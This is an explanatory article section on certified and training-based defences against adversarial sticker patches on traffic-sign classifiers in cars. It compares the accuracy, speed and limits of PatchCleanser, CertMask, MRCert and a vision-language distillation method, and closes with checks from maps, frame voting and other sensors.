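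With a vision transformer on ImageNet and a square patch covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser has 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy. The same network without a defence has 84.8% clean accuracy, so PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. The best earlier certified defence in Xiang and colleagues' comparison had 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy.

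The defence is slow, however. It takes about 672 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 30 mph travels 9 metres. Using fewer, larger masks cuts the time to 79 milliseconds but lowers certified accuracy to 44.3%.

The guarantee also depends on guessing the patch's size and shape. On 500 test images, certified accuracy is 68.2% for a square patch covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% if the attacker may use any rectangle of the same area. With two 1% squares it is 45.8%, because the classifier must then be right under every set of four masks. Many stickers on road signs don't fit the single-square assumption. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes stickers that follow a sign's edge, with success rates of up to 90%. A square mask large enough to cover the whole outline would also hide the sign.

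### When the mask hides the message

Masking protects road signs poorly, even when the patch is a small square. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to ordinarily trained sign classifiers and could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of GTSRB images. A mask over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. In a small network, a mask over the centre caused an error rate of 50% to 59%, compared with about 3% for a mask near the border.

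The proposed remedy is to train the classifier on images of signs with two of the defence's own masks applied, favouring masks near the centre. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 when patches cover 2.4% of the image.

| | Ordinary training, no defence | Ordinary training, PatchCleanser | Masked training, PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.2% | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified accuracy | – | 4.8% | 60.0% |
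| Accuracy under a tested patch attack | 76.6% | 74.6% | 85.7% |

The defence with masked training lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points, much more than on ImageNet. The 85.7% figure may be too high, because Saxena and colleagues computed the patches against the classifier rather than the whole defence. The 60.0% figure holds against any attacker who uses one patch of that size. Saxena and colleagues used 2,000 test images, digital patches and a single training run.

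### Newer certified defences

*PatchCleanser* remained the usual benchmark for years, and *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still treats it as the state of the art for classifiers that give one label per image. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report much higher certified accuracy on ImageNet, 75.5% against a 2% patch, with 84.5% clean accuracy.

CertMask uses only one round of masking. It places the masks so that exactly six of them cover each possible patch. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label. The paper's theorems cover mask placement and do not show whether this vote gives the right answer.

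An attacker might be able to exploit the vote. If a seventh mask hides most of the patch, the classifier may give the right label there too. The right label then appears seven times, and CertMask returns the wrong majority label. Until a proof covers this case, CertMask's 75.5% is not the same kind of guarantee as PatchCleanser's 62.1%. CertMask's single round isn't necessarily faster either. By Lyu and colleagues' formula, their settings for a 2% patch need 1,176 masks, while PatchCleanser needs 36 predictions when those in its first round agree.

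PatchCleanser's certificate applies to clean test images with known labels, but images from a camera on the road have no known labels and may already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, prove that the obvious adaptation, which checks whether any two masks change the label, can never certify a successfully attacked image, because the mask that hides the patch always changes the label back.

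MRCert therefore looks for one mask after which no two further masks change the label. If the label also stays the same after three further masks, MRCert issues a certificate. On ImageNet, with patches 16 pixels wide, it certifies 35.1% of attacked images, while PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, certifies none. Zhou and colleagues assume that the image contains at most one patch.

All these defences protect classifiers. They don't stop a sticker from hiding a sign from the detector that has to find it first.

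### Help from a vision-language model

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) trains sign classifiers without any attacked images. A vision-language model first describes the training signs in words, such as "octagonal red sign". A separate text model turns the descriptions and sign names into lists of numbers. During training, one extra loss term pulls the network's features for each image towards the numbers for the correct sign's description. Another teaches the network which signs have similar names. The finished classifier runs without either language model, so the method does not slow it down.

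The researchers tested four network designs on two sign collections. Against digital versions of the 2018 stickers, the new method raised accuracy by 1.9 to 7.9 points. It also raised accuracy on unaltered images in seven of the eight cases. In one case, JPEG compression raised accuracy against the stickers by 8.7 points, compared with 4.4 for the new method, but it made the same network less accurate against artificial shadows.

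They also stuck two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19% of it, and photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. The four networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 of 16 with the new method. The test was very small, and the 16 readings are far from independent because they share one sign, one pattern and four distances.

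MohajerAnsari and colleagues computed their digital attacks on other networks and did not test attackers with direct access to the models, which they left for future work. They also did not compare against adversarial training, so the results don't show whether language helps more than training on patches would.

### What the rest of the car can add

A car can also check what its camera reads against other information, such as a map of speed limits. This would have exposed the error when McAfee's tape made a camera read a 35 mph sign as 85. Maps go out of date, though, and may not include roadworks, so the car needs a rule for when the map and camera disagree. Taking the lower limit would stop an attacker from making the car speed, but a fake 5 km/h sign could still slow it down.

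Taking a majority vote over several frames helps only if the attack fails in most of them. If each frame is fooled independently, a vote over nine frames is wrong about 10% of the time when the attack works in 30% of frames, and about 90% of the time when it works in 70%. Remembering a sign after one correct reading protects better against attacks that hide the sign, but it also preserves false readings.

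Xiang and colleagues suggest running PatchCleanser on only some frames of a video. It takes 672 milliseconds per image, so a car approaching a sign at 30 mph could check about five frames in the last 50 metres.

Other sensors can catch errors that an adversarial pattern causes only in the camera. The optical rain sensor in many cars responds to water on the glass, so a picture on a television shouldn't start the wipers. Lidar and radar measure distance with laser pulses and radio waves, so they should still detect a pedestrian whom a patch hides from the camera. They help much less with an altered speed-limit sign, because tape hardly changes its shape.
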